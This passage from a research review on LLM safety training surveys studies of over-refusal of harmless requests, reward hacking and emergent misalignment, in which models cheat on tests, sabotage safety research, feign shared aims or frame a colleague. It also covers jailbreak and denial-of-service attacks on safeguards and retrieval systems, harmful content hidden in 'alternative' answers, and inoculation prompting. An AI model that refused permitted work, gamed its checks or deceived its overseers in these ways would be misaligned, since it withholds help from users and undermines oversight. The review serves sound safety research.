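Several defences strengthen the connection between recognising harm and refusing. These defences suggest that developers don't have to choose between models that recognise harm and models that resist this attack, as they would if good judgement were the underlying problem.

One defence is to have the model reason before it answers. The attack succeeded on 98.7% of requests to GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, when it did no reasoning, but on only 6.9% at medium effort and 0.2% at high effort. Hoang and colleagues attribute this to the model's training in deliberative alignment. Reasoning did not help every model. The attack's success rate on GPT-5 rose from 33.7% at low effort to around 51.5% at medium and high. On Claude Sonnet 4.6 it stayed above 93% at every setting, and on Qwen 3.6 35B it rose from 43.5% without reasoning to 95.2% with it.

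Chua and colleagues directly trained models to activate the harmfulness and refusal directions together on harmful inputs. Across four jailbreaks, this cut the average success rate from 43.0% to 9.2% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 63.2% to 13.3% on Qwen-2.5-7B. On a standard set of borderline prompts, Llama's false refusals fell from 10.9% to 3.5%, whereas ordinary refusal training on the same data raised them to 23.9%.

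The method relies on a harm signal. The code-based jailbreak hides the harm from the model, and its success rate on Llama fell only from 35.0% to 29.0%. Someone with the weights could also undo the defence by training the model on about 160 harmful examples. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead removed the refusal direction at random points during training, so that the model had to learn to refuse without it. They report that attack success fell by about 95% across four model families and six attacks. Neither group tested its defence against Hoang and colleagues' attack.

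Good judgement of harm could help defend against the attack if a separate filter checked replies before users saw them. According to the theory, the attack produces replies the model would flag, so a filter with similar judgement would catch them. If the attack succeeded 99% of the time and a filter caught 95% of the harmful replies, about 5% of requests would still get through. An attacker who also disguised the reply would succeed more often. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may not capture such safeguards outside the model.

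*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) provides small-scale evidence for this approach. A monitor that read the harm signal inside Qwen2.5-1.5B caught every harmful prompt, with no false alarms, in an attack that writes the start of the model's answer. Adding the same signal to the model's activations worked much less well. With the best settings, the model again refused 71–83% of harmful requests, but it also refused 40–50% of harmless ones.

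A developer's filter cannot stop an attacker from rewriting answers after they leave the system, as in West and Aydin's last scenario. Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) later proposed, in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, building values into the pre-training text from the start so that knowledge, skills and values are much harder to separate, but they have not tested this. Li and colleagues' experiment suggests a possible drawback, since the model with the less distinct representation of toxicity was also harder for its developers to correct.

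## Refusals of harmless requests and the partial answers meant to replace them

Several of the defences described so far also made models refuse harmless requests more often. The standard example, used in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), is "how do I kill a Python process?" The question asks how to stop a running program written in the Python programming language, and "kill" is the ordinary word for this. A model that refuses has reacted to the word "kill", which also appears in questions about murder. In the same paper, Llama-2-7B-Chat refused to explain how to "kill the lights" in a room, on the grounds that it should not encourage violence.

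### How refusals spread to harmless requests

Most words in a harmful request are harmless. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for help making a video in which actors pose as satisfied customers. Only the deception is harmful, but the request also contains "can you help me" and the idea of making a video. Refusal training pairs the whole request with a refusal, so any part of it can become a shortcut to refusal unless other training examples show that part in a harmless setting. The opening word became such a shortcut for LLaVA.

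To test this explanation, Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o remove the harm from each harmful training request and keep everything else, so that a request about breaking into a filing cabinet became one about opening it legally. They then gave refusal training to a version of Llama 3 that had lost most of its refusals. The model refused 3.6% of the cleaned-up requests before this training and all of them afterwards. When general harmless examples made up 80% of the weight in the loss, it still refused 71.4%. It refused 45.4% of looser rewordings that kept only the general idea, so refusals spread more to requests that closely resembled the harmful ones.

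Refusals also spread to requests with no obvious resemblance to harmful ones. In another test, the training included about 22,000 general harmless examples, and the model went from refusing no school mathematics problems to refusing 95.75% of them. Replacing the general examples with 248 based on the cleaned-up requests reduced this to 1%, but raised the share of harmful requests answered on one benchmark from 1.4% to 8.0%. Harmless training examples therefore seem to help most when they resemble the harmful ones, and adding more that don't seems to do little. The training was much cruder than what large developers do, and Xue and colleagues counted refusals by looking for stock phrases. But they compared the same model before and after refusal training, and the increase in refused mathematics problems is far too large for miscounting to explain.

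False refusals also share much of their internal mechanism with correct ones, but developers can at least partly separate the two. When Wang and colleagues removed the direction in Llama-2-7B-Chat's activations associated with false refusals, the share of harmful requests the model answered rose from 2.3% to 46.1%. When they removed only the part of that direction not shared with correct refusals, the model answered 65.6% of a difficult set of harmless prompts, up from 14.8%, and only 3.1% of the harmful requests.

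### Measuring false refusals

For several years the usual test was XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones. *Think Before Refusal* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that, among older chat models, the first 7-billion-parameter Gemma refused 48% of the prompts and Llama-2-7B refused 16%. Current models refuse almost none of these prompts. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six commercial models in August 2026, and none refused more than 3%. Researchers have therefore moved to harder sets such as OR-Bench-Hard and FalseReject, each with more than a thousand prompts. The table gives refusal rates on these three sets and on HarmBench, whose requests are harmful.

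| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject | HarmBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% | 82.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% | 91.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% | 94.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.6% | 23.6% | 28.7% | 94.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% | 98.4% |

Among the six models, those that refused more harmful requests generally refused more harmless ones too. The sample is small, but before-and-after comparisons show the same pattern. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports that two safety-training methods each made a small DeepSeek reasoning model respond safely to every direct harmful request. But its false refusals on XSTest rose from 1.6% to 41.2% with one method and 36.4% with the other. XSTest can therefore still detect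 safety training that greatly increases false refusals, even though it no longer separates the best models.

The Opus 5 row combines two kinds of refusal. On OR-Bench-Hard, a separate classifier stopped 17.4% of the prompts, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. Retraining the model to refuse less would leave nearly three-quarters of those refusals in place. (The other models had few such blocks, and the table leaves them out.)

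Refusal rates also depend on how refusals are counted. Jordan counted a refusal only when two AI judges from other companies agreed on it. GPT-5 mini refused 20.9% of all the prompts in the study, including harmful ones, by this method, but 32.8% by a search for stock refusal phrases. The search overcounted because the model often opens with such a phrase and then answers. For Opus 5, the search undercounted, giving 7.0% instead of 11.5%. The prompt labels are also imperfect, as Neuwinger and colleagues found, so a perfect model should not score zero.

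These sets greatly overstate how often ordinary users encounter refusals, because their prompts were chosen to provoke them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives refusal rates on 100,000 real chat prompts for three open-weight models: 2.3% for Beam, 2.7% for Nemotron 3 Ultra and 4.3% for GPT-OSS-120B. Some of those refusals were probably correct, because the sample may still have contained harmful requests.

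Models wrongly refuse requests much more often when the user's work involves dangerous subjects. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorised cyber defence competition and found that models refused 12.2% of requests. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of equivalent requests without them. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave many models the same biology research prompts, and their refusal rates ranged from 0.6% to 94.9%. Three models refused more than half of the prompts written to be legitimate.

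### The form of the training answers

Xue and colleagues changed the requests in the training data, while *Refuse without Refusal*, from September 2026, keeps the requests fixed and changes the answers. A typical training answer to a harmful request combines a stock refusal ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") with a reason. The researchers fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests, and rewrote the answers to the harmful requests in several ways. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The last two columns come from two sets of harmful requests.

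| Training answers to harmful requests | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | Harmful: AdvBench | Harmful: MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reason | 39% | 2% | 2% |
| Stock refusal alone | 48% | 3% | 2% |
| Reason, then stock refusal | 60% | 2% | 4% |
| One of 15 varied refusals, then reason | 55% | 2% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reason | 44% | 2% | 4% |
| Reason alone | 71% | 2% | 6% |
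| Reason alone, naming the requested action | 80% | 4% | 5% |

Dropping the stock refusal raised the share of harmless prompts answered from 39% to 71%. The model still declined nearly all harmful requests by explaining what was wrong with them. The other three base models in the study showed the same general pattern.

The thank-you row shows that a phrase containing no refusal did almost as much damage as the stock refusal, which suggests that any fixed opening causes trouble when it appears only in answers to harmful requests. A likely explanation is that the model can learn to predict the opening from an alarming word, and the rest of the answer then follows from the opening. This is consistent with Qi and colleagues' finding that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens. It is also consistent with an inspection of the words that most influenced the start of the model's answers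 to harmless XSTest prompts. Those words carried the meaning of the question in 98.7% of cases after training on reasons alone, but in only 8.8% after training that included the stock refusal.

The researchers also tried adding the stock refusal only to answers to requests containing one particular word. When the word was "shoot", the share of harmless "shoot" questions the model answered fell from 88% to 72%. For "kill", it fell from 82% to 76%, a difference of only three questions out of 50.

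Training on reasons alone probably reduced safety slightly, since Mistral also answered more of the MaliciousInstruct requests after it (6%, up from none). But across four sets of jailbreak-style prompts, Llama's average rate of harmful answers was 20% with reasons alone and 21% with the stock refusal included.

Si and colleagues got a similar benefit without removing the refusal. They trained base models on refusals that began with a reflection on whether the request was harmful. With reflections written by GPT-4, Llama-2-70B answered 96% of the harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 64% after ordinary refusal training, and it answered no more of the harmful requests. In both studies, the model did better when its training answers had it work something out before committing to a response.

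### Refusal as denial of service

False refusals become a security problem when someone can cause them on purpose. An attacker who can insert text into a system's input, through a shared prompt template or a document the system reads, may be able to make harmless requests look unsafe, so that the system refuses legitimate users. This is a form of denial of service, the security term for an attack that stops people from using a service. It doesn't require the model to produce harmful output.

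*LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2024) tested several safeguards against attacks that make them reject legitimate requests. Llama Guard 3, a model that screens requests for another model, rejected more than 97% of legitimate requests after a short insertion with no obviously dangerous meaning. GPT-4o refused less than 16% under a similar attack. Part of this gap comes from the attacker's access, because the strongest attack on Llama Guard 3 used its public weights. Without the weights, the attack still blocked between 51% and 87% of requests, far more than GPT-4o refused.

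Newer safeguards were not better protected. The seven versions of the attack that Zhang and colleagues tried with access to the weights succeeded, on average, about 76% of the time against the first Llama Guard and 93% against the third. They also tried two defences designed for jailbreaks. Both weakened the attack, but the safeguards then caught fewer than 30% of unsafe requests.

A similar attack works on systems that look up documents before they answer. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, found that adding a single document could stop such a system from answering a chosen question. A business might use this to keep bad reviews out of an AI-written summary. The victim is unlikely to notice, since refusals are common and, unlike false answers, contain no claims to fact-check. Models with higher safety scores tended to be more vulnerable. This is only indirect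 evidence about safety training, because the comparison is between different models and some of the refusals cited a lack of information rather than a danger.

The problem is hard to train away because a system often should stop when it receives a warning. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (2026) describes robots that halt when an attacker injects short safety alerts into their audio input. Telling the robot to ignore injected alerts also makes it ignore genuine ones. Attackers who can insert text can disrupt a model in other ways, but this attack depends on safety training, because a model that never stopped for safety reasons would be immune to it.

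### Scoring the answer instead of the request

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it replaced much of its refusal training with a method it calls safe completions. Refusal training teaches a model to either comply fully or refuse, depending on the apparent intent of the request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives an example of how this goes wrong with o3, an earlier OpenAI model. When asked for technical details about igniting fireworks, o3 answered in full if the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused to give the same details if the wording sounded more suspicious. Many questions about biology and computer security are dual-use, with both legitimate and harmful purposes, and the wording often doesn't show which one the user has in mind.

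Under the new method, the model learns three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. It should still refuse a user who states a harmful aim. Reinforcement learning then gives each answer the reward

$$r = h \cdot s$$

where $s$ is a safety score from 0 for a severe violation of OpenAI's policy to 1 for full compliance, and $h$ is a helpfulness score from 0 to 1. An answer can earn a high $h$ by doing what the user asked or by offering useful alternatives. These invented scores show how the rule treats five answers to a dual-use request:

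| Answer | $h$ | $s$ | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operational detail | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| General explanation | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| General explanation with slightly too much detail | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

A bare refusal now scores very low, which discourages false refusals, and a dangerous answer scores zero however helpful it is. But the answer in the last row scores slightly higher than the fully compliant answer above it. Multiplying the scores lets a model trade a small violation for a larger gain in helpfulness. Whether that trade raises the combined score depends on how sharply the safety score falls when an answer begins to reveal too much.

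To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They gave both versions about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT and graded the answers automatically. The safe-completion version was safer than the refusal-trained one on dual-use prompts. The two were about equally safe on harmless and malicious prompts, except that the safe-completion version was slightly less safe on malicious requests about illegal activity. When only safe answers were counted, the safe-completion version was slightly more helpful on harmless and dual-use prompts, and more than a point more helpful on malicious ones, on a four-point scale. Part of the gain on malicious prompts comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest score.

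Human raters who did not know which model had written each answer largely agreed. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained answer more helpful 30% of the time. GPT-5 Thinking's safety rate was also higher than o3's, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 points on malicious ones. Those two models differ in much more than their safety training, so the matched pair is better evidence for the method, even though its gains were smaller.

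*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that trains models to give explanations and safer alternatives instead of bare refusals. But partial answers make overcaution harder to measure, because a count of refusals misses cases such as a biologist who asks a harmless question and gets only generalities. In *RefusalBench*, the overall refusal rate on biology prompts was about 31%, and counting partial answers raised it to 47%. The increase was larger for harmless prompts (18.0 points) than for dual-use ones (13.5 points).

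### Harm inside the alternative

A partial answer can also contain the harm it was meant to leave out. Wang, Sycara and Xie (2026), in *Jailbreaking Frontier Foundation Models Through Intention Deception*, divide each response into a direct answer, which may be a refusal, and any alternative that the model offers. Let $D=1$ if the direct answer is harmful and $A=1$ if the alternative is. Then

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(D=1) + P(D=0,\ A=1)$$

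The first term is ordinary jailbreaking. Wang, Sycara and Xie use "para-jailbreaking" for the second, in which the model declines or avoids the harmful request but offers an alternative that still contains harmful information. They attacked four models with 100 requests from each of two sets of harmful requests, and ran the whole test twice, each time with a different attacking model. The table shows the range across the four resulting tests.

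| Model | Harmful direct answer | Harm only in the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76–96% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77–98% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14–25% | 13–34% |
| GPT-5 | 9–19% | 43–60% |

GPT-5 revealed harmful information less often than GPT-4o in every test, with totals of 52% to 79%, compared with 76% to 96% for GPT-4o. But most of GPT-5's failures were in the alternative answers it offered, and a test that checked only whether it had refused the request would have missed them.

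GPT-4o dates from before safe completions, so the experiment includes an older, refusal-trained model on the same requests. Its zero in the last column is partly a matter of definition, since a conversation counts there only if the model never gave a harmful direct answer, and GPT-4o usually did. But in the 55 conversations across the four tests where GPT-4o avoided a harmful direct answer, it never gave a harmful alternative. GPT-5 avoided a harmful direct answer in 349 conversations and gave a harmful alternative in 206 of them (59%). Harmful alternatives therefore look like a kind of failure that GPT-5 has and GPT-4o mostly lacks.

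It is less clear whether safe completions caused the weakness. The two models differ in many other ways, and Wang, Sycara and Xie tested neither o3 nor a refusal-trained version of GPT-5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same weakness, even though a different company, Anthropic, trained it. But Anthropic may have used a similar approach. Yuan and colleagues note that it had reported training an earlier Claude model to prefer answers that were both within policy and more helpful.

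The reward rule is a plausible cause. If the safety scorer rates alternatives as harmless by default, $s$ stays close to 1 while each extra detail raises $h$, so training would favour alternatives that reveal more. Wang, Sycara and Xie likewise suspect that models' safeguards treat helpful alternatives as safe, but they inferred this from the models' outputs and could not examine GPT-5's training.

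OpenAI's best counterevidence is that the remaining failures are less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, an automated grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The matched pair showed the same shift towards milder failures on general ChatGPT prompts, so the difference is probably due partly to safe completions and not just to a newer model. However, Yuan and colleagues did not report severity under a sustained attack like the one in the later paper, and that paper's judge recorded only whether an answer was harmful. An alternative that revealed one minor detail would count the same as one that revealed most of a dangerous procedure. Running the same attack on OpenAI's matched pair and grading the severity of the answers would show whether safe completions create harmful alternatives and how much those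 alternatives matter.

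## Alignment training that leaves misbehaviour behind cues

A tester can find a harmful alternative in GPT-5's answer by reading the whole answer. Other misbehaviour is harder to find because it appears only when the prompt contains a particular cue. Researchers have planted such cues on purpose, as in the backdoor experiments described earlier, but attempts to make a model behave well can also create them by accident.

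### From insecure code to broad misbehaviour

In the original experiment on emergent misalignment, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The users had not asked for flaws, and the answers did not mention them. Afterwards the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code.

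Two comparisons suggest why. Models trained on secure answers to the same requests behaved normally. Models trained on the same insecure answers apparently did too, if the user in the training data had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Betley and colleagues concluded that the apparent motive mattered more than the flaws in the code. Insecure code that nobody asked for looks like the work of someone malicious, and a model that learns to write like that person may do so on other subjects too.

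In the usual test, the model answers eight open questions, such as how to make money quickly, and an AI judge rates the answers. Even in the original experiment, the result depended on the form of the prompt. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the insecure-code model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, but 65% of the time when the prompt resembled a coding task.

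### Good behaviour in chat, misbehaviour in agent tasks

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found emergent misalignment in more realistic training. They told a model about ways to cheat on coding tasks, either in its prompt or in synthetic documents added to its training data, and then used reinforcement learning to train it on tasks where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat. It also began to sabotage safety research, cooperate with malicious users and pretend to share its developers' aims, although the training had rewarded none of these other behaviours.

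The researchers then tried to repair the model with RLHF on prompts that resembled ordinary chat. Its misbehaviour disappeared in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the earlier misbehaviour remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent. The model had misbehaved in both settings before the RLHF, so the repair did not create the misbehaviour in agent tasks, but it did remove the signs of it from the tests that were easiest to run. Chat tests can also mislead more directly. *ClawSafety* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which a model refused a harmful request in its text while carrying it out through tool calls.

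Three remedies worked. The first was to stop the model from learning to cheat, and the second was to make the RLHF prompts more varied, so that safety training also covered situations unlike chat. The third was inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable. It reduced misalignment by 75% to 90% even though the model still cheated, and Anthropic has begun to use it in training Claude.

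### Replications with mixed results

Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat this experiment exactly, because the model and training tasks are private. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, rebuilt it at the UK AI Security Institute with two sizes each of Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS, both open model families. When the prompt described the loopholes, all four models learned to cheat under most settings. Broader misalignment was less consistent. Among these runs, the ones the researchers singled out as most misaligned had an average misalignment rate of only 4.0% to 6.4% over six tests.

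When the models learned about the loopholes from synthetic documents instead, both Olmo models cheated and neither GPT-OSS model did. Average rates of misaligned behaviour in the four Olmo runs ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%. Much of this came from one scenario, in which an AI trading assistant can gain influence by framing a colleague for breaking the rules. The smaller Olmo model framed the colleague in 65% of trials in one run and 39% in another. Part of the increase may be unrelated to cheating, since a version of the smaller model trained without the loopholes also became slightly more misaligned.

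Later training runs on Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B gave a clearer negative result. Both models learned a wide range of cheats without any documents describing the cheats, but showed essentially no broader misalignment. Supervised training on bad examples could still make them misaligned. The documents may matter because they present cheating as a single trait with a bad reputation, though nobody has isolated their effect.

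Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, did reproduce the effect. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so honest solutions would fail. The models that learned to cheat became more misaligned, but inoculation prompting kept their misalignment scores close to those of models that never cheated. Golechha and colleagues had found no measurable benefit from inoculation in their models, so its success may depend on the model or the training setup.

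Jose and Stastny also tested a preventive measure that backfired. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix loopholes. This belief was meant to keep the model from seeing itself as malicious when it learned to cheat. The model expressed the belief in tests, even under hostile questioning. Yet after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had not seen the documents. With four runs in one group and five in the other, every run with the documents would score higher than every run without them by chance once in 126 times.

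Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents, which were meant to break the link between cheating and misalignment, strengthened it instead. The difference between the groups remained when they excluded a test that had shown some misalignment before any reinforcement learning. A related method worked better in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), where an intervention before fine-tuning on risky advice cut misaligned answers from 41% to 17% on questions outside the training topic.

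### Good data that hid the problem

The chat and agent tests in Anthropic's experiment differed in many ways. Dubiński and colleagues looked for narrower cues. They mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in various proportions and fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the mixtures. Each model then answered the eight standard questions 100 times, both without a system prompt and with one that asked for the answer as Python code. They repeated each training run with at least three random seeds.

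| Training data | Misaligned answers, standard questions | With the coding cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: insecure code only (original experiment) | 20% | 65% |
| GPT-4o: 90% insecure code | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o: 20% insecure code | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1: 90% insecure code | below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4.1: 20% insecure code | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o: insecure code, then 10,000 good examples | 0.1% | 0.41% |

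The top row comes from the earlier paper, so it is only roughly comparable with the others, but the contrast is large. Making a tenth of the data harmless brought GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers on standard questions close to zero. Cutting the share of insecure code further, from 90% to 20%, barely changed its answers to prompts with the coding cue. A developer who ran only the standard test would have thought that making the first tenth of the data harmless had solved the problem.

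Coding prompts already drew out more misalignment in the original experiment, so the good data did not create this cue. The gap between cued and uncued answers was larger there (45 points) than in the GPT-4o model trained on 20% insecure code (about 22 points). Adding good conversations reduced misbehaviour in both conditions, but proportionally much more where the cue was absent, which makes the model safer but the remaining failure harder to discover.

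Training on good examples after the insecure code worked much better than mixing the two, and removed nearly all of the cued misalignment. The 0.41% in the last row corresponds to about ten answers out of 2,400, and the 0.1% to two or three. Dubiński and colleagues found most of the cued misalignment in two of the eight questions, and the original GPT-4o showed none, so the remaining misalignment is probably real. But it is far too small to support a general claim that later safety training leaves dangerous behaviour behind cues.

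The cue can also be a topic. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When a user's complaint about being bored was changed from a road trip to a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, as were 4.3% of its answers to a question about making money quickly in the maritime industry. Here the training data did create the cue, because only the harmful recipes involved fish.

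The researchers also retested the teaching examples that had seemed safe in the original experiment. GPT-4.1 models trained on them gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the question came with a similar statement about preparing a class. Models trained on secure code still gave almost no misaligned answers with the same statement. GPT-4o showed hardly any effect (0.3%). The earlier test missed the weakness in GPT-4.1 because its questions did not include the context of the training examples.

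These results support a simple account of what the model learns. It can learn to reproduce harmful examples by changing its behaviour everywhere or only in similar contexts. Training on good examples from other contexts discourages the general change but has little effect on the specific one, which can therefore remain.

### A preventive prompt that became a cue

Inoculation prompting uses the same division deliberately. Suppose a developer has training examples that teach something useful but also contain bad behaviour. The developer adds an instruction $p$ that asks for the bad behaviour, trains the model to give the answers $y$ when it sees $p$, and leaves $p$ out when people use the model:

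$$\text{training raises } \log P_w(y \mid p, x), \qquad \text{users receive answers from } P_w(\,\cdot \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the user's request and $w$ the model's weights. If the instruction already explains the bad answers, the model has less reason to change how it behaves without the instruction. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that this greatly reduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-32B, while the models kept the narrow skill that the data taught.

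The method's weakness is that training teaches the model what to do when $p$ is present. Dubiński and colleagues tested this on GPT-4.1 with 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. All 90 questions asked for the same unusual answer format. After ordinary fine-tuning, models answered "Hitler" 31% of the time when a prompt requested this format and asked their name.

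The researchers then trained ten models with an inoculation prompt about adopting unexpected characters in role play. Inoculation largely worked in nine of them, and seven of those nine claimed to be Hitler in at most 1% of answers when there was no system prompt. When the researchers restored the inoculation prompt, the nine models claimed to be Hitler almost 100% of the time. The researchers left the tenth model out of this analysis because inoculation had failed. The failure had previously appeared in about a third of answers, and it now appeared in nearly all of them, but in a narrower set of circumstances.

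This is good evidence that preventive training created a cue. The same system prompts had no consistent effect on models trained without inoculation, with some raising the rate and others lowering it. In the inoculated models, prompts that the developers had never used could also set off the behaviour, including an instruction to be funny in role play and an instruction never to adopt an unexpected character. The effect of the funny instruction ranged from 0% to 90% between training runs, so a developer could have learned little about one run by testing another.

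The effect on general misalignment was much smaller. On the eight standard questions, the rate was 11% without inoculation, 6% with it, and 13% when the inoculation prompt was added back. A different inoculation prompt suppressed the persona in every run, and only very similar wording brought it back. Such a cue can therefore become very strong, but the near-100% figure should not be used as an estimate for inoculation in general.

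The results for insecure code are less clear. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code with an inoculation prompt that called the assistant malicious gave misaligned answers under several innocent system prompts, including one that asked it to be truth-seeking. Neither the original GPT-4.1 nor a version trained on secure code did this. But the comparison did not include a model trained on insecure code without inoculation, which might have responded to those prompts in the same way. The innocent prompts could therefore have brought out misalignment that inoculation failed to suppress, rather than acting as cues that inoculation created.

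Anthropic's better results may come partly from the kind of training. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own answers, which the inoculation prompt has already made likely, so training has less to change. Dubiński and colleagues approximated this by training GPT-4.1 on its own false answers to trivia questions. With the inoculation prompt restored, 11.6% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's false answers. Training on its own answers also eliminated misalignment under prompts that resembled the inoculation prompt. Using a model's own answers also helped with DeepSeek-V3.1 but not with Qwen3-32B.

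Training on written reasoning also helped. After training on another model's ordinary answers, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 18.4% of the time under the inoculation prompt. Training on full reasoning traces reduced this to 3.1%, possibly because the traces explain why the false answer is acceptable. Anthropic's models reason throughout training. Anthropic's researchers had also tried rewriting finished episodes to include an inoculation prompt and training on them with supervised learning, but this did not prevent misalignment, especially in agent tasks.

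Whether an innocent prompt acts as a cue depends partly on how the model represents it. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B on five kinds of bad advice with an inoculation prompt. The models gave misaligned answers an average of 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% with the inoculation prompt. For many other prompts, the researchers compared the model's internal state just before its answer with its average state during training. The similarity between the two states correlated at 0.89 with the rate of misaligned answers, compared with 0.67 for similarity in the prompts' wording.

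A developer could use such a measure to choose which prompts to test, but would need access to the model's internals and the training examples. Kwon and colleagues also caution that a correlation does not show that the internal state causes the misbehaviour.

### Clean data that made a cue stronger

Mixing in good data reduced misbehaviour in the experiments so far, but Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found conditions in which it increases it. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples of reward hacking, all with an inoculation prompt that told the model its only goal was to pass a grading script. Training on this data alone had almost no effect. Under the same prompt, the trained model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time, compared with 4.3% for the original.

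The researchers then replaced 80% of the examples with the original model's harmless answers to similar tasks, under an ordinary assistant prompt. Misaligned answers rose to 15.7% under the inoculation prompt but stayed at 4.5% under the ordinary prompt, about the same as before training. A system prompt that only resembled the inoculation prompt produced 9.5%. These figures are averages of three runs, each measured at its worst point during training, so they may overstate the final rates. But the researchers measured the runs without the harmless answers in the same way and trained every model for the same number of steps.

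The kind of clean data mattered. Replacing it with general instructions gave 9.7%, and replacing it with school mathematics gave 6.0%, no higher than with no clean data. The clean examples seem to have helped the model work out what the bad ones had in common. When every example contains both a small task, such as writing a poem or a function, and the inoculation prompt, the model can't tell from the data which of the two goes with cheating. Adding similar tasks without the prompt and without cheating lets it learn that cheating goes with the prompt.

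Clarke and colleagues express this idea in a small regression model. Each bad example has a large feature for the task and a small one for the cue, and training penalises large changes to the original model. The share of the unwanted trait that appears when the cue turns up in an ordinary conversation is then

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of bad and clean examples, and $q$ runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for a close match. The constants $a$ and $c$ measure how strongly the penalty resists linking the trait to the task and to the cue. Since the task feature is larger, a small change is enough to link the trait to it, so $a$ is much smaller than $c$.

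With the researchers' illustrative values, $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$, and 5,000 bad examples, the last term in the denominator is $1{,}500/50=30$ when there is no clean data, and $L$ is about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples reduces that term to 0.015 and raises $L$ to 76%. Adding unrelated data instead gives $q=0$, and $L$ stays at about 3%.

An experiment with a harmless trait showed a change of similar size. The bad examples were 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael, written by a copy of Qwen3-8B that had been instructed to speak German. A model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists for other users to the training data, written without that instruction, the model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and never answered other users in German. Training for longer on the original lists had no such effect.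 The German answers disappeared when the researchers removed the names from the data.

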